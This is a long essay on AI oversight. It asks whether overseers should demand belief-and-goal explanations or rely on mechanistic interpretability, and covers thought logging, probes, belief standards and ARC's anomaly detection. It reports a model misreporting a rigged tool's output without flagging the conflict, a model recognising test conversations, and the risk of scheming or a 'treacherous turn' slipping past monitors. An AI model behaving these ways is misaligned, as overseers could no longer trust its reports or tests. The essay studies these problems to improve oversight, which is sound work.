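# Should Oversight of AI Systems Rely on Human-Style Reasons?

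## What overseers need to know and the kinds of account they can ask for

Oversight of an AI system means checking it to predict what it will do, diagnose its faults, correct them, and hold someone to account for the results. When people oversee other people, they do much of this by asking for reasons. A human-style reason explains an action by citing a belief, a goal or an intention, as when an employee tells her manager that an invoice went out late because she thought the client had moved the deadline. Modern AI systems can give such explanations when asked, but philosophers and AI researchers disagree about whether anything inside the systems corresponds to them. Overseers therefore have to choose what kind of account to ask for.

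### The case of 491 and 492

Before Anthropic released its language model Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, the company's researchers noticed that it sometimes misreported what a software tool had returned. In one test, they asked it to use a code-running tool to solve a simple arithmetic problem whose answer is 491, but they had rigged the tool to return 492. Opus 4.6 reported 491, which was the correct answer but not what the tool had returned, and did not mention the conflict. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) adds that the model's standing instructions described tool outputs as hidden from the user for security reasons, but also required accurate reports.

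An overseer who wants a human-style reason for what the model did has at least two to choose from. The model may have meant to deceive, believing the user could not check and wanting to pass off its own figure as the tool's. Or it may have trusted its own sum over a tool that looked broken, roughly as a competent bookkeeper would with a faulty calculator, though a good bookkeeper would also mention the calculator.

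An internal account of the same event contains no beliefs or goals. The model computed an answer while processing the question, before it called the tool, and a pattern that the researchers label "ends in 91" was active in its internal state. A second pattern, "ends in 92", was active on the tool's output. Both patterns influenced the number the model was about to write, but "ends in 91" had the stronger influence.

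A counterfactual test changes one thing and checks whether the output changes, without assuming either explanation. For example, the overseer could have the tool return 493 or 12. If the model still reported 491 every time, the overseer would know that the tool's output makes no difference to the answer on sums like this one. The overseer could also make clear in the instructions that the user can see the tool's output. A model trying to deceive the user would then have little to gain from the false report, but a precomputed answer should still override the tool's output. These tests are illustrations, and Anthropic does not describe running them. Neither would distinguish "it trusted its own sum" from the "ends in 91" account, and perhaps no test should, since the two may describe the same event in different terms.

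According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanied the model, the researchers first suspected intentional deception because they found active internal patterns related to bugs and deception. They then built an attribution graph, a map of which internal patterns influenced which others on the way to an output, and it showed the two answers competing. They concluded that the precomputed sum, not an intention to deceive, had produced the false report. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reached the same conclusion with a tool that translates internal states into English sentences. References to deception appeared at the misreported answer but not in the text leading up to it, so the team interpreted these references as "the model registering the discrepancy rather than planning to deceive."

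That is less reassuring than it first sounds. Patterns for deception and error were active just after the model gave its answer, and when the researchers had it continue the conversation in the user's voice, it wrote lines such as "hold on, are you sure the output is 491?" Anthropic therefore concluded that the model went on to recognise its own report as misleading. (One tool's description of this moment had the assistant giving "a subtly wrong answer", which is odd, given that 491 is the correct sum.)

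The evidence against a plan to deceive is decent but not conclusive. The translation tool reads the network at only one depth, so it could miss a plan represented elsewhere, and it sometimes produces false sentences. The attribution graph deserves more weight because it concerns causes, but it only estimates influence. The researchers do not describe switching off the "ends in 91" pattern to see whether 492 still came out.

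### What goes on inside a language model

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It converts each token into a long list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Each layer draws information from earlier tokens into the list for the current one, a step called attention, and then transforms the result. From the final list, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, has 28 layers and 3,584 numbers in each list. Training sets the weights, the fixed numbers that govern all these steps. Because no engineer writes the weights, people can't learn why a model gave a particular answer by reading the program.

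An activation is the list of numbers at one point in a model's computation. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), an announcement for general readers, compares activations to neural activity and describes them as encoding "Claude's thoughts". In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), Šekrst and Geld reply that whether activations are thoughts is debated. They worry that a regulator who reads such phrases will treat a machine-written description as testimony.

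A feature is a pattern in the activations that tends to occur with a particular property of the input or output, such as a number's ending in 91. Single positions in the list rarely match single features. The usual explanation is that a model has more features than positions and has to overlap them. Researchers often separate the features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild each activation from a handful of entries in a large dictionary. Training doesn't name the entries, so a person or another model looks at the texts on which an entry is most active and writes a label, such as "ends in 91". Šekrst and Geld point out that a label can fit those texts well and still capture only something that happens to occur with the feature.

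A circuit is a set of features or other components, together with the causal links by which they produce a behaviour. A small example is the route from the arithmetic question through "ends in 91" to the reported answer. Written reasoning, also called chain of thought, is the text a model produces while working towards an answer. People can read it without special tools, but it may not match the model's underlying computation.

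Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation fits what actually produced the behaviour. Under Šekrst and Geld's stricter definition, an explanation is faithful when the role it gives to an internal state is the role that state plays in producing the output. Their example comes from earlier work at Anthropic, in which researchers asked a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. A "Texas" feature became active before the model answered "Austin". When the researchers suppressed that feature and activated a "California" feature in its place, the model answered "Sacramento". This change is evidence that the Texas feature had helped produce the original answer.

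It is easy to mistake a sensible explanation for a faithful one. Suppose Opus 4.6 had written that it relied on its own sum because the tool looked faulty. That reason would be sensible, but it would be unfaithful if the model had never compared the two numbers before answering.

### Beliefs, goals and folk psychology

Folk psychology is the everyday practice of explaining and predicting people's behaviour by their beliefs, desires and intentions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as a Theory* (1997) separates at least three senses of the term, and the one that matters for oversight is the capacity to predict and explain behaviour. The basic units of folk psychology are propositional attitudes. A proposition is something a sentence can state that can be true or false, such as that it is raining. An attitude is a way of relating to a proposition. For example, one can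 believe that it is raining, want it to rain, fear that it will, or suppose so for the sake of argument.

David Chalmers (2025) argues in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that overseers need to know a system's attitudes, such as its beliefs and goals, and not just which concepts are active in it. If the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active, the system could be representing the instruction to kill humans or the instruction not to. Even if overseers know the full proposition, they still need to know whether the system believes it or has it as a goal. For example, a system that believes lenders often refuse loans to some group is describing the world, but one that aims for those refusals is dangerous.

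The 491 case has the same gap. Deception features could be active because the model intended to deceive, because it believed the report it had just given was deceptive, or simply because the topic of deception had come up. The researchers tried to close the gap with timing and causal influence. An intention should be at work before the act, and they found arithmetic there. This is an inference about an attitude from evidence about features, and overseers who want human-style reasons from inside a model will need many more like it.

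### Four jobs, and why one account may not do them all

An overseer may not need to know why a model does something in order to predict it. Someone who wants to know how often Opus 4.6 misreports tool results can rig a few thousand tools to return wrong answers and count the misreports. But in situations unlike the tested ones, the prediction depends heavily on which explanation is right. If the model deceives whenever it believes nobody can check, it will also deceive in areas unrelated to arithmetic, whereas if its precomputed sums outweigh its tools' results, it will misreport sums.

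Diagnosing a fault requires locating the part of the system, or of its training, that produced it. Correcting it also requires a change that fixes the fault without breaking much else, which a good diagnosis may not provide. *Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested whether diagnosis leads to correction in medical triage, using 400 short patient cases that physicians had sorted into 144 hazardous and 256 benign. Qwen 2.5 7B flagged only 65 of the hazardous cases in its answers. Yet a simple classifier trained on the model's activations would rank a random hazardous case above a random benign one about 98 percent of the time, so the activations contained information about the hazards that the answers did not reflect.

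The researchers then tried to correct the model's errors using what they had found inside it. Their best method, which pushed the activations in the direction associated with correct detections, recovered 19 of the 79 missed hazards but made 4 of the 65 correct answers wrong. They also used a sparse autoencoder to identify 3,695 features associated with hazards, but amplifying the top twenty changed no outcomes. In a second model, built around medical concepts that a user can adjust by hand, the best setting of the relevant concepts corrected 17 of 85 misses but lost 25 of 47 correct detections, which was no better than adjusting concepts at random.

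Both models are small, and the researchers trained the autoencoder on text from only the 400 cases, so its zero result is probably weak evidence about better autoencoders. A classifier can also succeed by extracting information that the model doesn't use, which may explain much of the gap. Even so, an overseer can have an excellent detector for a fault and no way to fix it.

Holding someone to account requires a different kind of explanation, one that people outside the laboratory can use. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) distinguishes explanations that justify using a model at all, explanations that offer recourse by showing how to get a different result in future, and explanations that help people contest a decision already made. Telling a refused loan applicant "You would have got the loan with a larger deposit" shows her what to do next time, but not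 whether the refusal was wrong, which she may need to know for an appeal. A circuit diagram of the model would help her even less, though the bank's engineers might find it useful.

Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, argue that developers, clinicians and policymakers need different accounts because they make different decisions. They would judge an explanation by whether it changes what someone decides. This standard is useful, but a false explanation can also change decisions. *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (2026) treats it as vital that people who use an explanation to correct faults, predict behaviour in critical systems or assign responsibility know whether it reflects how the system actually works or rationalises its behaviour afterwards.

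### Three answers

Some think overseers should insist on human-style reasons. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) argue that explanations of algorithmic decisions should refer to beliefs and goals, as people do when they justify their actions to one another, instead of a tool's "architectural innards". They add that human decision-makers are themselves far from transparent. A legal commentary on Verfassungsblog argues similarly that if the human standard of explanation stays in place for public agencies, they remain fully responsible for their decisions and citizens can question them in ordinary language.

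However, AI systems may have no such reasons to report. *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy* (2022) observes that a hiring committee explains its decision by describing what its members believed and how that fitted their goal of finding the right candidate, but many philosophers deny that present algorithms have beliefs and goals at all. Chalmers's view partly avoids this problem. He expects that "belief" and "desire" may have to be replaced by more refined categories, and he is willing to count even a thermostat as having a goal in a thin sense.

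Others would accept nonhuman representations, provided that someone can test whether changing a feature changes the output as the account predicts, as it did in the Texas swap. Nobody would need to decide whether "ends in 91" amounts to a belief. Šekrst and Geld note that tracing such a graph takes a great deal of human effort for each prompt, while people use production models billions of times a day. A deeper problem, in their view, is that the tests work best on ordinary behaviour. For a hidden objective in a deployed model, nobody has the true answer to check against.

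The remaining option is to rely on tests and track record, meaning a method's measured accuracy over many past cases, without any account of how it works inside. People already trust one another in a similar way. Young (2022), writing for the British Psychological Society, reports an argument by Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues that the demand for transparent algorithms is paradoxical, since judges, recruiters and doctors do not have to explain every decision either. A hospital that took this route would count how many emergencies a triage system caught and missed, without examining its activations. The hospital would need cases with known answers, and future cases would have to resemble past ones. Language models pose a further problem, because a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. When the UK AI Security Institute showed Opus 4.6 pairs of conversations, one real and one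 simulated, the model picked out the simulation 80 percent of the time.

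## Philosophical arguments for and against describing AI systems by beliefs and goals

In principle, someone with a model's weights and unlimited time could predict everything the model writes without mentioning beliefs or goals. Chalmers accepts this but still wants overseers to look for beliefs and goals. The full calculation would be too long for people to follow, and although it would predict an action, it wouldn't explain why the system took it. It would also miss patterns across systems. Two chess programs with entirely different weights might both give up a piece because they judge that doing so will win, and a calculation for either one wouldn't show this shared reason. Chalmers expects algorithmic explanations to predict better than explanations based on beliefs and goals in many cases, and he thinks overseers can use both.

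### Thought logging

Chalmers proposes "thought logging", in which a second system would read an AI system's internal states and record the AI's beliefs, goals and other propositional attitudes as they change. His toy log for a chess program has four entries: the program has the goal of winning, judges with 80 percent confidence that moving its queen to f8 will win, adopts the goal of making that move, and makes it. A fuller log would link each entry to the earlier ones that helped produce it and identify the internal mechanisms responsible.

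For Opus 4.6 and the rigged calculator, such a log might record the judgement that the sum is 491, followed directly by the report of 491. Or it might also record, between the two, a goal of keeping the user from finding out about 492. An overseer who could trust the log would not need to infer the model's intention from timing and causal influence, as Anthropic's researchers did.

The idea comes from a puzzle that the philosopher David Lewis posed in 1974. If we knew every physical fact about a man called Karl, how could we work out what he believes, wants and means? Nobody has ever had such facts about a person, but engineers have nearly all the computational facts about an AI system and can rerun it under whatever conditions they like, so Chalmers thinks the puzzle is more practical for machines.

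Engineers lack a rule for inferring a system's attitudes, such as beliefs and goals, from its computations. Most theories of what makes an internal state about something appeal to information, use, or both. A state represents cats by the information test if it tends to occur when there are cats in the input, and by the use test if it drives behaviour directed at cats. The information test works badly for abstract concepts such as democracy, and the use test often fails to settle which of several things a state represents.

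Chalmers goes through the current methods and finds that each falls well short of a log:

- A probe, which is a classifier trained on a model's activations, can read off whether the model represents a given proposition as true. But researchers need a separate probe for each proposition, and they must already know when it is true. That is easy for a board game and hard for most other things.
- Sparse autoencoders don't need a list of propositions in advance, but they mostly find concepts. Researchers have only early ideas about how a model combines "Australia" and "hot" into the claim that Australia is hot. A feature may not even be a concept the model is using: one that is active whenever a model flatters its user could mark the flattery without the model representing flattery at all.
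- Editing a stored fact gives fragile results. After researchers changed a model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, it advised people to fly to Rome to see it, but it didn't complete "Rome has a tower called" with the Eiffel Tower.
- Written reasoning already comes in sentences, but it is often unfaithful and leaves a lot out.

Most of these methods do not extend to goals in any obvious way, which is a serious gap if the purpose is safety. Many philosophers also hold that what a state is about depends partly on the system's surroundings. If they are right, facts about the system's internals could never be enough to complete the log. Chalmers expects the work to take decades and grants that a sophisticated system could find many ways to evade logging.

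A more radical worry is that there may be no single correct log. *Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?*, a 2026 conference abstract, applies an old argument from W. V. Quine and Donald Davidson that incompatible sets of beliefs and desires can fit all the evidence about an agent equally well. A man who carries an umbrella on a sunny day may expect rain, or he may expect sun and want to look prepared. More evidence would rule out some interpretations, but might always leave more than one. Wilder, in the newsletter post *Do LLMs have beliefs*, adds that strange enough beliefs can make any behaviour look rational, so an interpreter has to assume some standard for what a rational agent ought to believe.

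This argument assumes that only the interpretation that makes the best sense of an agent determines what the agent believes. Anyone who thinks a belief is a particular internal state will reject that assumption. The argument is also a bigger problem for some oversight tasks than for others. If two logs predict the same behaviour in every situation, an overseer who only wants predictions can use either. But if the system intended a harm according to one log and merely foresaw it according to the other, whoever has to assign blame has no basis for choosing between them.

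### Two theories of what a belief is

Representationalists such as Jerry Fodor and Fred Dretske hold that believing it is raining means having an internal state that represents the rain and plays the right part in producing behaviour, for instance by combining with a wish to stay dry. Interpretationists hold that a system believes it is raining if ascribing that belief, together with others, explains its behaviour well, whatever its internal workings. Daniel Dennett, the best-known interpretationist, calls this method the intentional stance. An observer treats the system as a rational agent, works out what it should believe and want in its situation, and predicts that it will act accordingly.

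Lederman and Mahowald, in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024), give three tests of whether beliefs and desires explain behaviour well. The explanation must be accurate, make predictions in a wide range of circumstances, and let people derive those predictions easily. The idea that an apple falls because it wants to reach the ground is easy to use, but it predicts almost nothing, since nobody can tell when the apple will want to fall without seeing it fall. "She wants coffee" predicts much more, including that she will buy a cup, that she won't want another after drinking several, and that she may well want one tomorrow. Beliefs and desires are a poor explanation of ELIZA, an early chatbot, because they don't predict its mistakes, whereas treating it as a table of stock replies does.

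Describing a system by its beliefs works better for language models than for ELIZA. A language model told that Lu is a professor of French history may add that Lu teaches students, holds office hours and reads French. The complete explanation of this behaviour involves the training data and billions of weights, and nobody can use it to make a quick prediction. The description "the model believes that Lu is a professor of French history" is easy to use and correctly predicts much of the behaviour.

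Lederman and Mahowald also have an argument based on names. They asked GPT-4 to pick a real historical figure, invent a new name for that person and describe them. It invented "Marion Starlight", apparently for Robespierre, and described a revolutionary who became involved in the Committee of Public Safety and died in the Thermidorian Reaction. If no text in the training data used that name for Robespierre, the model can't have copied this use of it from a human writer. On a standard theory, introducing a name requires an intention to refer to someone by it, so people who deny that models have intentions need a different theory of naming.

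They conclude that if interpretationism is true, there is evidence that language models have beliefs, desires and intentions. This doesn't imply that the models are conscious or highly intelligent, since on many philosophical views spiders and fish have beliefs too. They also say that constant self-contradiction would count against their conclusion. If a model contradicted itself about Lu at every turn, nobody could usefully describe it as having beliefs about Lu. If it did so on every subject, interpretationists would say that it had no beliefs at all.

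One premise of Lederman and Mahowald's argument seems doubtful. They expect that internal explanations of language models will stay too unwieldy to replace talk of beliefs and goals, much as neuroscience does not replace talk of what people want. They may be right about whole models, but an explanation of a single behavior can be short and easy to use. For example, "the precomputed sum outweighed the tool's result" leads to different predictions from "it meant to deceive". An interpretationist can reply that this only shows the intent was wrongly attributed. Still, the case for attributing beliefs depends on how good the alternatives are, so it would weaken if researchers found many such compact explanations.

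Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), are more cautious about beliefs, though not about representations. They argue that language models meet five conditions drawn from the main theories of representation: their internal states carry information about the world, help to cause their behaviour, take part in recognisable reasoning, have a structure that mirrors what they represent, and result from a selection process such as training. But beliefs and desires also require stable dispositions to act, and they find the evidence for these inconclusive.

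Their best evidence for such dispositions is the behaviour of coding agents, which break a task into parts, write a plan, test the result and revise the plan when it fails. But they point out that the user supplies the agent's goal, that each session starts with no memory of earlier ones (an engineering choice that developers can change), and that training produces tendencies that shift with the wording of the prompt. They think this instability may be the most serious threat to the idea that models have beliefs and desires, and they sketch two replies. The first is that each conversation may create a separate agent, so that one wants to write poems and another wants to win at chess. The second is that a single stable goal, such as pleasing the user, may explain all the variation, and the model's inconsistent statements may be lies.

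Neither reply helps an overseer much. If every conversation creates a new agent, beliefs and goals established in a test may not carry over to the next conversation, and knowing them loses most of its value. The goal of pleasing the user is compatible with almost any output unless someone specifies beforehand what would please the user, and explaining an apple's fall by its desire to fall has the same problem.

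Goldstein and Levinstein think the question will be easier to settle on the representationalist theory, because researchers have complete access to a model's internals but only limited behavioural evidence. Even on this theory, though, an internal state may not count as a belief if it guides the model's behaviour under one wording of a question but not another. On both theories, then, the answer depends a good deal on how consistently models behave when the wording and setting change, which researchers can measure.

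### Four conditions, and the difference between believing and accepting

Representationalists also need a way to tell which internal states are beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein (2025), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four conditions:

- **Accuracy.** The representation should mostly be right on matters where we would expect the system to have true beliefs.
- **Coherence.** Its instances should fit together. A model that represents "Paris is in France" as true should represent the denial as false.
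- **Uniformity.** The system should represent truth in the same way across different subjects, such as geography and chemistry.
- **Use.** The representation should typically help to produce the system's output.

Each condition excludes something that could be mistaken for a belief. A probe can reach high accuracy by detecting a pattern that merely correlates with truth in its training sentences, and tests of coherence and uniformity can expose this error. The condition of use excludes information that a model contains but doesn't use, which may describe the hazard information in the triage model's activations. *When Does an AI State Count as a Belief?*, a set of unsigned notes, quotes Herrmann and Levinstein as saying that the conditions are a matter of degree, and that the better a state meets them, the more it helps to think of it as a belief.

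Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, object that a state could meet all four conditions and still not be a belief. They use the philosopher Michael Bratman's distinction between believing a claim and accepting it, which means treating it as good enough to act on, whether or not one believes it. When drawing up a budget, for example, a charity's treasurer may accept that a grant won't arrive while believing that it probably will. What she accepts guides her decisions, fits with the rest of her plan, affects many parts of it, and may well be true.

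The difference appears when the treasurer's circumstances change. Beliefs respond to evidence and otherwise stay much the same across contexts, whereas what a person accepts varies with what is at stake. If a friend offered her a small bet on the grant, she might bet that it would come. But researchers usually train a probe on sentences labelled true or false, and those labels contain no information about stakes. Friedman and Duede therefore doubt that current probes can separate belief from acceptance. They also doubt that a probe can distinguish "true" from "widely believed by experts", since mostly the same sentences would get both labels.

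Whether a model believes a claim or merely accepts it affects how we should expect it to behave. Suppose a model treats it as settled that its instructions come from an authorised administrator. If it believes this, evidence of an impostor should change its behaviour, but a larger payoff should not. If it merely accepts this to get through routine work, it might act quite differently when the stakes rise.

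Intentions raise similar problems, because the same internal evidence can fit both the claim that a model has an intention and the claim that it doesn't. When a model writes a rhyming couplet, a candidate last word that it doesn't choose can still influence the line. The philosopher Williams, whose work Friedman and Duede discuss, takes this as evidence that the model lacks the commitment that a human intention involves. Friedman and Duede answer that people also keep a backup plan in mind, and often carry out their first plan in a way that leaves the backup open.

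Friedman and Duede want researchers to study a system's behaviour across many contexts before examining its internals. They treat the conversation as a language model's environment. Researchers can vary the model's training and standing instructions, the kind of prompt, the tools available and the text that has built up so far. Friedman and Duede also recommend severe tests, which a system would almost certainly fail if the hypothesis about it were false. In one experiment they use as an example, researchers asked models about matters such as a ban on single-use plastics and had them choose between disposable and reusable utensils. After the models debated the subject or read about it, they faced the same question and choice again, and both their stated opinions and their choices shifted. An overseer can act on that result, for example by monitoring how much text a model has accumulated,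 without deciding whether the model ever believed anything.

They take their model of good practice from research on weakly electric fish, which locate objects by sensing distortions in an electric field. Biologists had studied the fish using signals that covered the whole body. After watching the fish hunt, they realised that signals from prey are much narrower. When they applied narrow signals, they found a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed.

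The objection to probes holds only as long as researchers' data can't distinguish belief from acceptance. Researchers could vary the evidence and the stakes separately while recording a model's activations, and look for a state that changes with the evidence but not with the stakes. If they found one, the objection would fail for that model. Friedman and Duede allow for this, since they criticise current methods and do not claim that probes could never distinguish the two. So their argument is probably better understood as a reason to collect better data than as a reason to stop examining models' internals.

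Starting from behaviour works less well with models that recognise when they are being tested, a problem they mention briefly. They also accept that a finding in one context may not hold in another, and they consider the slow progress that results suitably careful. But an overseer who fears that a model hides a goal whenever it is tested has a strong reason to want internal evidence as well.

### Is folk psychology a good theory even of people?

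The argument so far assumes that beliefs and desires explain people well, which Patricia and Paul Churchland have long disputed. According to Chalmers, they consider belief and desire crude terms that inherit the vagueness of ordinary language. Eliminativists conclude that science should discard such terms as part of an outdated theory. If they are right, demanding human-style reasons from AI systems would extend a poor theory to subjects it fits even less well.

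Folk psychology has gaps. Lederman and Mahowald list shivering, digestion, slips of the tongue and invented memories as things people do that their beliefs and desires either don't explain or explain wrongly. They regard these as tolerable exceptions to a theory that works well overall, while an eliminativist would see them as evidence that the theory is wrong. The disagreement is partly about how well folk psychology predicts people compared with its rivals, and no current rival lets a person predict so easily whether a friend will want coffee. The case for eliminativism about people would be much stronger if neuroscience produced a rival that was more accurate and nearly as easy to use.

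Chalmers, who is already willing to refine the categories of belief and desire, answers that it will be hard to explain people or AI systems without something like goals and models of the world. His "generalised" propositional attitudes could include states that no sentence captures well, such as a mouse's internal map of its surroundings, which can still be right or wrong about where things are. This reply is reasonable, but it gives up some of the appeal of human-style reasons. If the new categories only loosely resemble belief and desire, people will have to learn them before they can read a thought log, and a refused loan applicant won't have learned them.

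Folk psychology could also work for people but not for AI. Chalmers thinks a system that wants something must tend to do what it believes will bring that thing about, because this is part of what wanting and believing are. If an AI system regularly failed to do this, whichever reasonable beliefs and goals we assigned to it, it would have no beliefs or goals in his sense. Current language models don't seem to fail so clearly. They learned from text written by people who explain themselves by beliefs and desires, so folk psychology may describe the models' writing quite well, even if it describes their computations badly.

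### Concepts that people lack

A model could have beliefs and goals that people are unable to state. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) compares the concepts a machine understands with those its human interpreter understands. An interpreter who already has all of the machine's concepts can follow them immediately. People could learn some of the concepts they lack through effort, good explanations or a translation. Others may be "alien concepts", which play a causal part in the model's computation but which nobody can effectively translate into human terms.

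Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, offer a possible example of a concept in M but not in H. In the second game of its 2016 match against the Go champion Lee Sedol, the program AlphaGo surprised experts with its 37th move and went on to win. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim suspect that the move reflected a general pattern that people have yet to understand. The concept may only be unfamiliar, rather than alien in the strict sense, because people may be able to learn it. Chess grandmasters have since learned new concepts from a related program, AlphaZero.

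Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that research into the mechanisms of neural networks depends on a conjecture they call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. Its strong form is that people can understand everything important to the behaviour of an intelligence within some class of explanatory complexity, and its weak form is that they can understand most of it. The conjecture is inspired by the theory of computation, in which any general-purpose computer can simulate any other, given enough time and memory. Minds that can explain things may be universal in a similar way, so that people with enough time, notes and tools could understand any other mind of the same class. Ayonrinde and Jaburi give no argument for the principle, but ask others to define it precisely and then prove or refute it.

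The pessimistic argument succeeds only if some concepts are both impossible for people to learn and vital to what a model does. AlphaGo's move is not evidence of that, and a failed attempt to teach a concept would be only weak evidence, since a better teacher might succeed. The strong form of optimism is equally hard to test, because nobody has yet defined the class of intelligences it covers or said how to measure what is "important". Researchers can make more progress on the weak form by checking how much of a model's behaviour they can predict from explanations that people understand.

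Even if optimism is true and people can understand most of a model's concepts, that may not be enough for oversight. A concept that takes an expert ten years to learn counts as understandable, but an official who has to approve a lending system this month can't learn it in time. Understanding most concepts is also a weak guarantee when the behaviour that overseers fear is rare. People might be able to explain almost all of a model's ordinary behaviour and still not grasp a concept that determines when it deceives them.

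### New words

Hewitt and colleagues, all at Google DeepMind, think people should invent words for concepts that humans and machines don't share. Researchers who use an existing word such as "sentiment" are tempted to assume that a model's concept matches their own, and using a new word would help them remember that it probably differs. People can also combine a new word with the rest of their language, which they can't do with a circuit diagram.

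To show how this could work, they added a new word to the vocabulary of Gemma, a Google language model, and gave it its own list of numbers. They trained only those numbers, using pairs of responses to prompts containing the word. One response in each pair was preferred and the other rejected, so the word came to stand for the difference between them. Because the rest of the model was unchanged, it behaved exactly as before on prompts without the word.

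The researchers replaced "ensure" with a new word in requests for responses of 400 to 600 or 600 to 1,000 words. Gemma never met the requested length on the test prompts with "ensure", but did so much more often with the new word. Another new word stood for diversity, and the researchers tested it by having the model repeatedly guess a whole number from 1 to 9. Random guessing would find the right number within ten tries 69 percent of the time. Gemma favoured 5 and 7 so strongly that its chance of finding the number was only about 20 percent even after 100 guesses, and the new word raised that chance substantially.

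These experiments show that people can give a model a human concept more precisely, but overseers worried about alien concepts need to learn from the model. Only a third experiment goes in that direction. The researchers had Gemma score its own responses and trained a word to stand for what it scored highly. When they used this word to ask for "extremely good" responses, Gemma rated the results 3.8 out of 5 on average, against 3.2 for "extremely not good" ones. When asked for a tiramisu recipe that was "extremely not good" in this sense, Gemma refused and warned about hazardous ingredients. The researchers learned from this that Gemma often gave its lowest scores to refusals, but they could have learned it by reading the scores, and nobody needed an unfamiliar concept to understand it.

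The main drawback of new words is that people can learn a name for something without understanding it. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that new words don't solve the problem of faithfulness. They judge a word by whether people can use it to communicate something useful, for example to get better answers. A word could meet that standard by helping people control the model even if they were wrong about what it meant. A convincing test would be to teach people a word for a machine concept and see whether they could then predict the model's behaviour on new cases better than people given only an ordinary description.

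### Translation into existing words

People may not need new words for machine concepts, because they often extend their knowledge by combining old ones, and a long description might capture a machine concept well enough. Hewitt and colleagues concede that this may be possible for any concept, though the descriptions could be long and cumbersome, like having to describe a house each time instead of saying "house". This weakens the claim in their paper's title, which becomes a claim about convenience rather than about what people can understand. Convenience still matters to an overseer who has to read thousands of descriptions.

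Translating a model's concepts into human terms assumes that no important concept is alien to humans. A fluent description may also omit the part of a concept that matters, and a reader who doesn't already understand the concept can't tell that anything is missing. Someone would have to check whether the description predicts what the model does.

### Explanations that a machine checks

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI safety, plans to use explanations that no person needs to understand. *Returning to ARC*, a 2026 essay by its returning executive director, describes the aim as finding mechanistic explanations of how a network behaves in training, using them to predict how it will behave elsewhere, and using the predictions to train it better. An automated search would produce the explanations. They would be formal objects that a computer could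 evaluate, and might be far too large for a person to read.

The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* illustrates one use. (ELK stands for eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report what it knows.) Suppose a model predicts what a camera will show in a vault that holds a diamond. In training, it predicts pictures of the diamond because the diamond stays where it is, and a computer finds an explanation of this pattern. Later the model predicts the same picture, but because a thief has tampered with the camera. The explanation from training no longer accounts for the prediction, so the computer raises an alarm, and no person has to know how the model represents diamonds or thieves.

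Filan (2023), introducing an interview with ARC's Mark Xu, describes the hope that strange events inside a network will be a warning sign of a "treacherous turn", when a system that has seemed cooperative acts against its overseers. ARC acknowledges that it does not yet have an adequate definition of an explanation, which is a large gap in the method. It has been trying to build one from heuristic arguments, which use a computation's structure to estimate what it will do. Unlike a proof, a heuristic argument can change when new information comes in.

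Other researchers have tried simpler versions. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026), an overseer starts with a trusted set of examples on which the model behaves normally. The method estimates whether a new output depends on the same parts of the model as those examples, and flags it as anomalous if it doesn't. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* reports that detectors based on internal features separated normal from anomalous cases well on some tasks but not all.

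According to *Returning to ARC*, ARC's plan depends on two assumptions. The first is that everything a computation does has a good explanation, just as mathematicians and physicists have nearly always managed to explain surprising patterns eventually. The essay considers this very likely. The second is that finding the explanation takes little more work than finding the behaviour, so an automated search like the one that trains networks could also explain them. The essay gives this less than even odds, and gives ARC about a 10 percent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. The second assumption would look doubtful if training kept producing behaviours easily while explaining them took more and more work. If the plan fails, the essay gives a significant chance that ARC will know within 6 to 12 months.

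Another objection, from a commenter on *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, is that a model's scheming may not affect its performance in training, so an explanation of that performance could leave the scheming out. The search for explanations would somehow have to include scheming without wasting effort on everything else that doesn't affect performance. Someone who has returned to ARC replied that ARC's answers to most such questions are much clearer in 2026 than they were a year earlier, though not necessarily more comforting.

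Even a working alarm would do only part of an overseer's job, because it could stop an action in time without showing what had gone wrong or how to fix it. Some alarms would be false, since unusual reasons are not always bad, and a model that already behaved badly in the trusted examples might not trigger the alarm. A person harmed by the system's decision could learn that the computer had detected nothing abnormal, which is not a reason she could dispute.

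## Experiments on how people give reasons and use machine explanations

A human-style reason at least gives people something to dispute. But those who argue for demanding such reasons from AI systems usually assume that people know why they acted, and that hearing their reasons helps others catch mistakes. Psychologists have been testing the first assumption since the 1970s. More recently, computer scientists have shown people a language model's answers with and without its written reasoning, to test whether the reasoning helps them catch the model's mistakes.

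### People's reports of their own reasons

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, describe a supposed consumer survey in which 52 passers-by judged the quality of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. The passers-by chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most. When interviewers asked for their reasons, nobody mentioned position, and almost everyone denied its influence when asked about it.

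In another of their experiments, 81 students memorised pairs of words and then answered questions such as "name a detergent". Memorising "ocean-moon" made them more likely to answer "Tide". Across eight such cues, the share of expected answers rose from 10 to 20 percent. Nearly all the students still remembered the word pairs, but they gave other reasons for their answers, such as that Tide was the best-known detergent or that their mothers used it.

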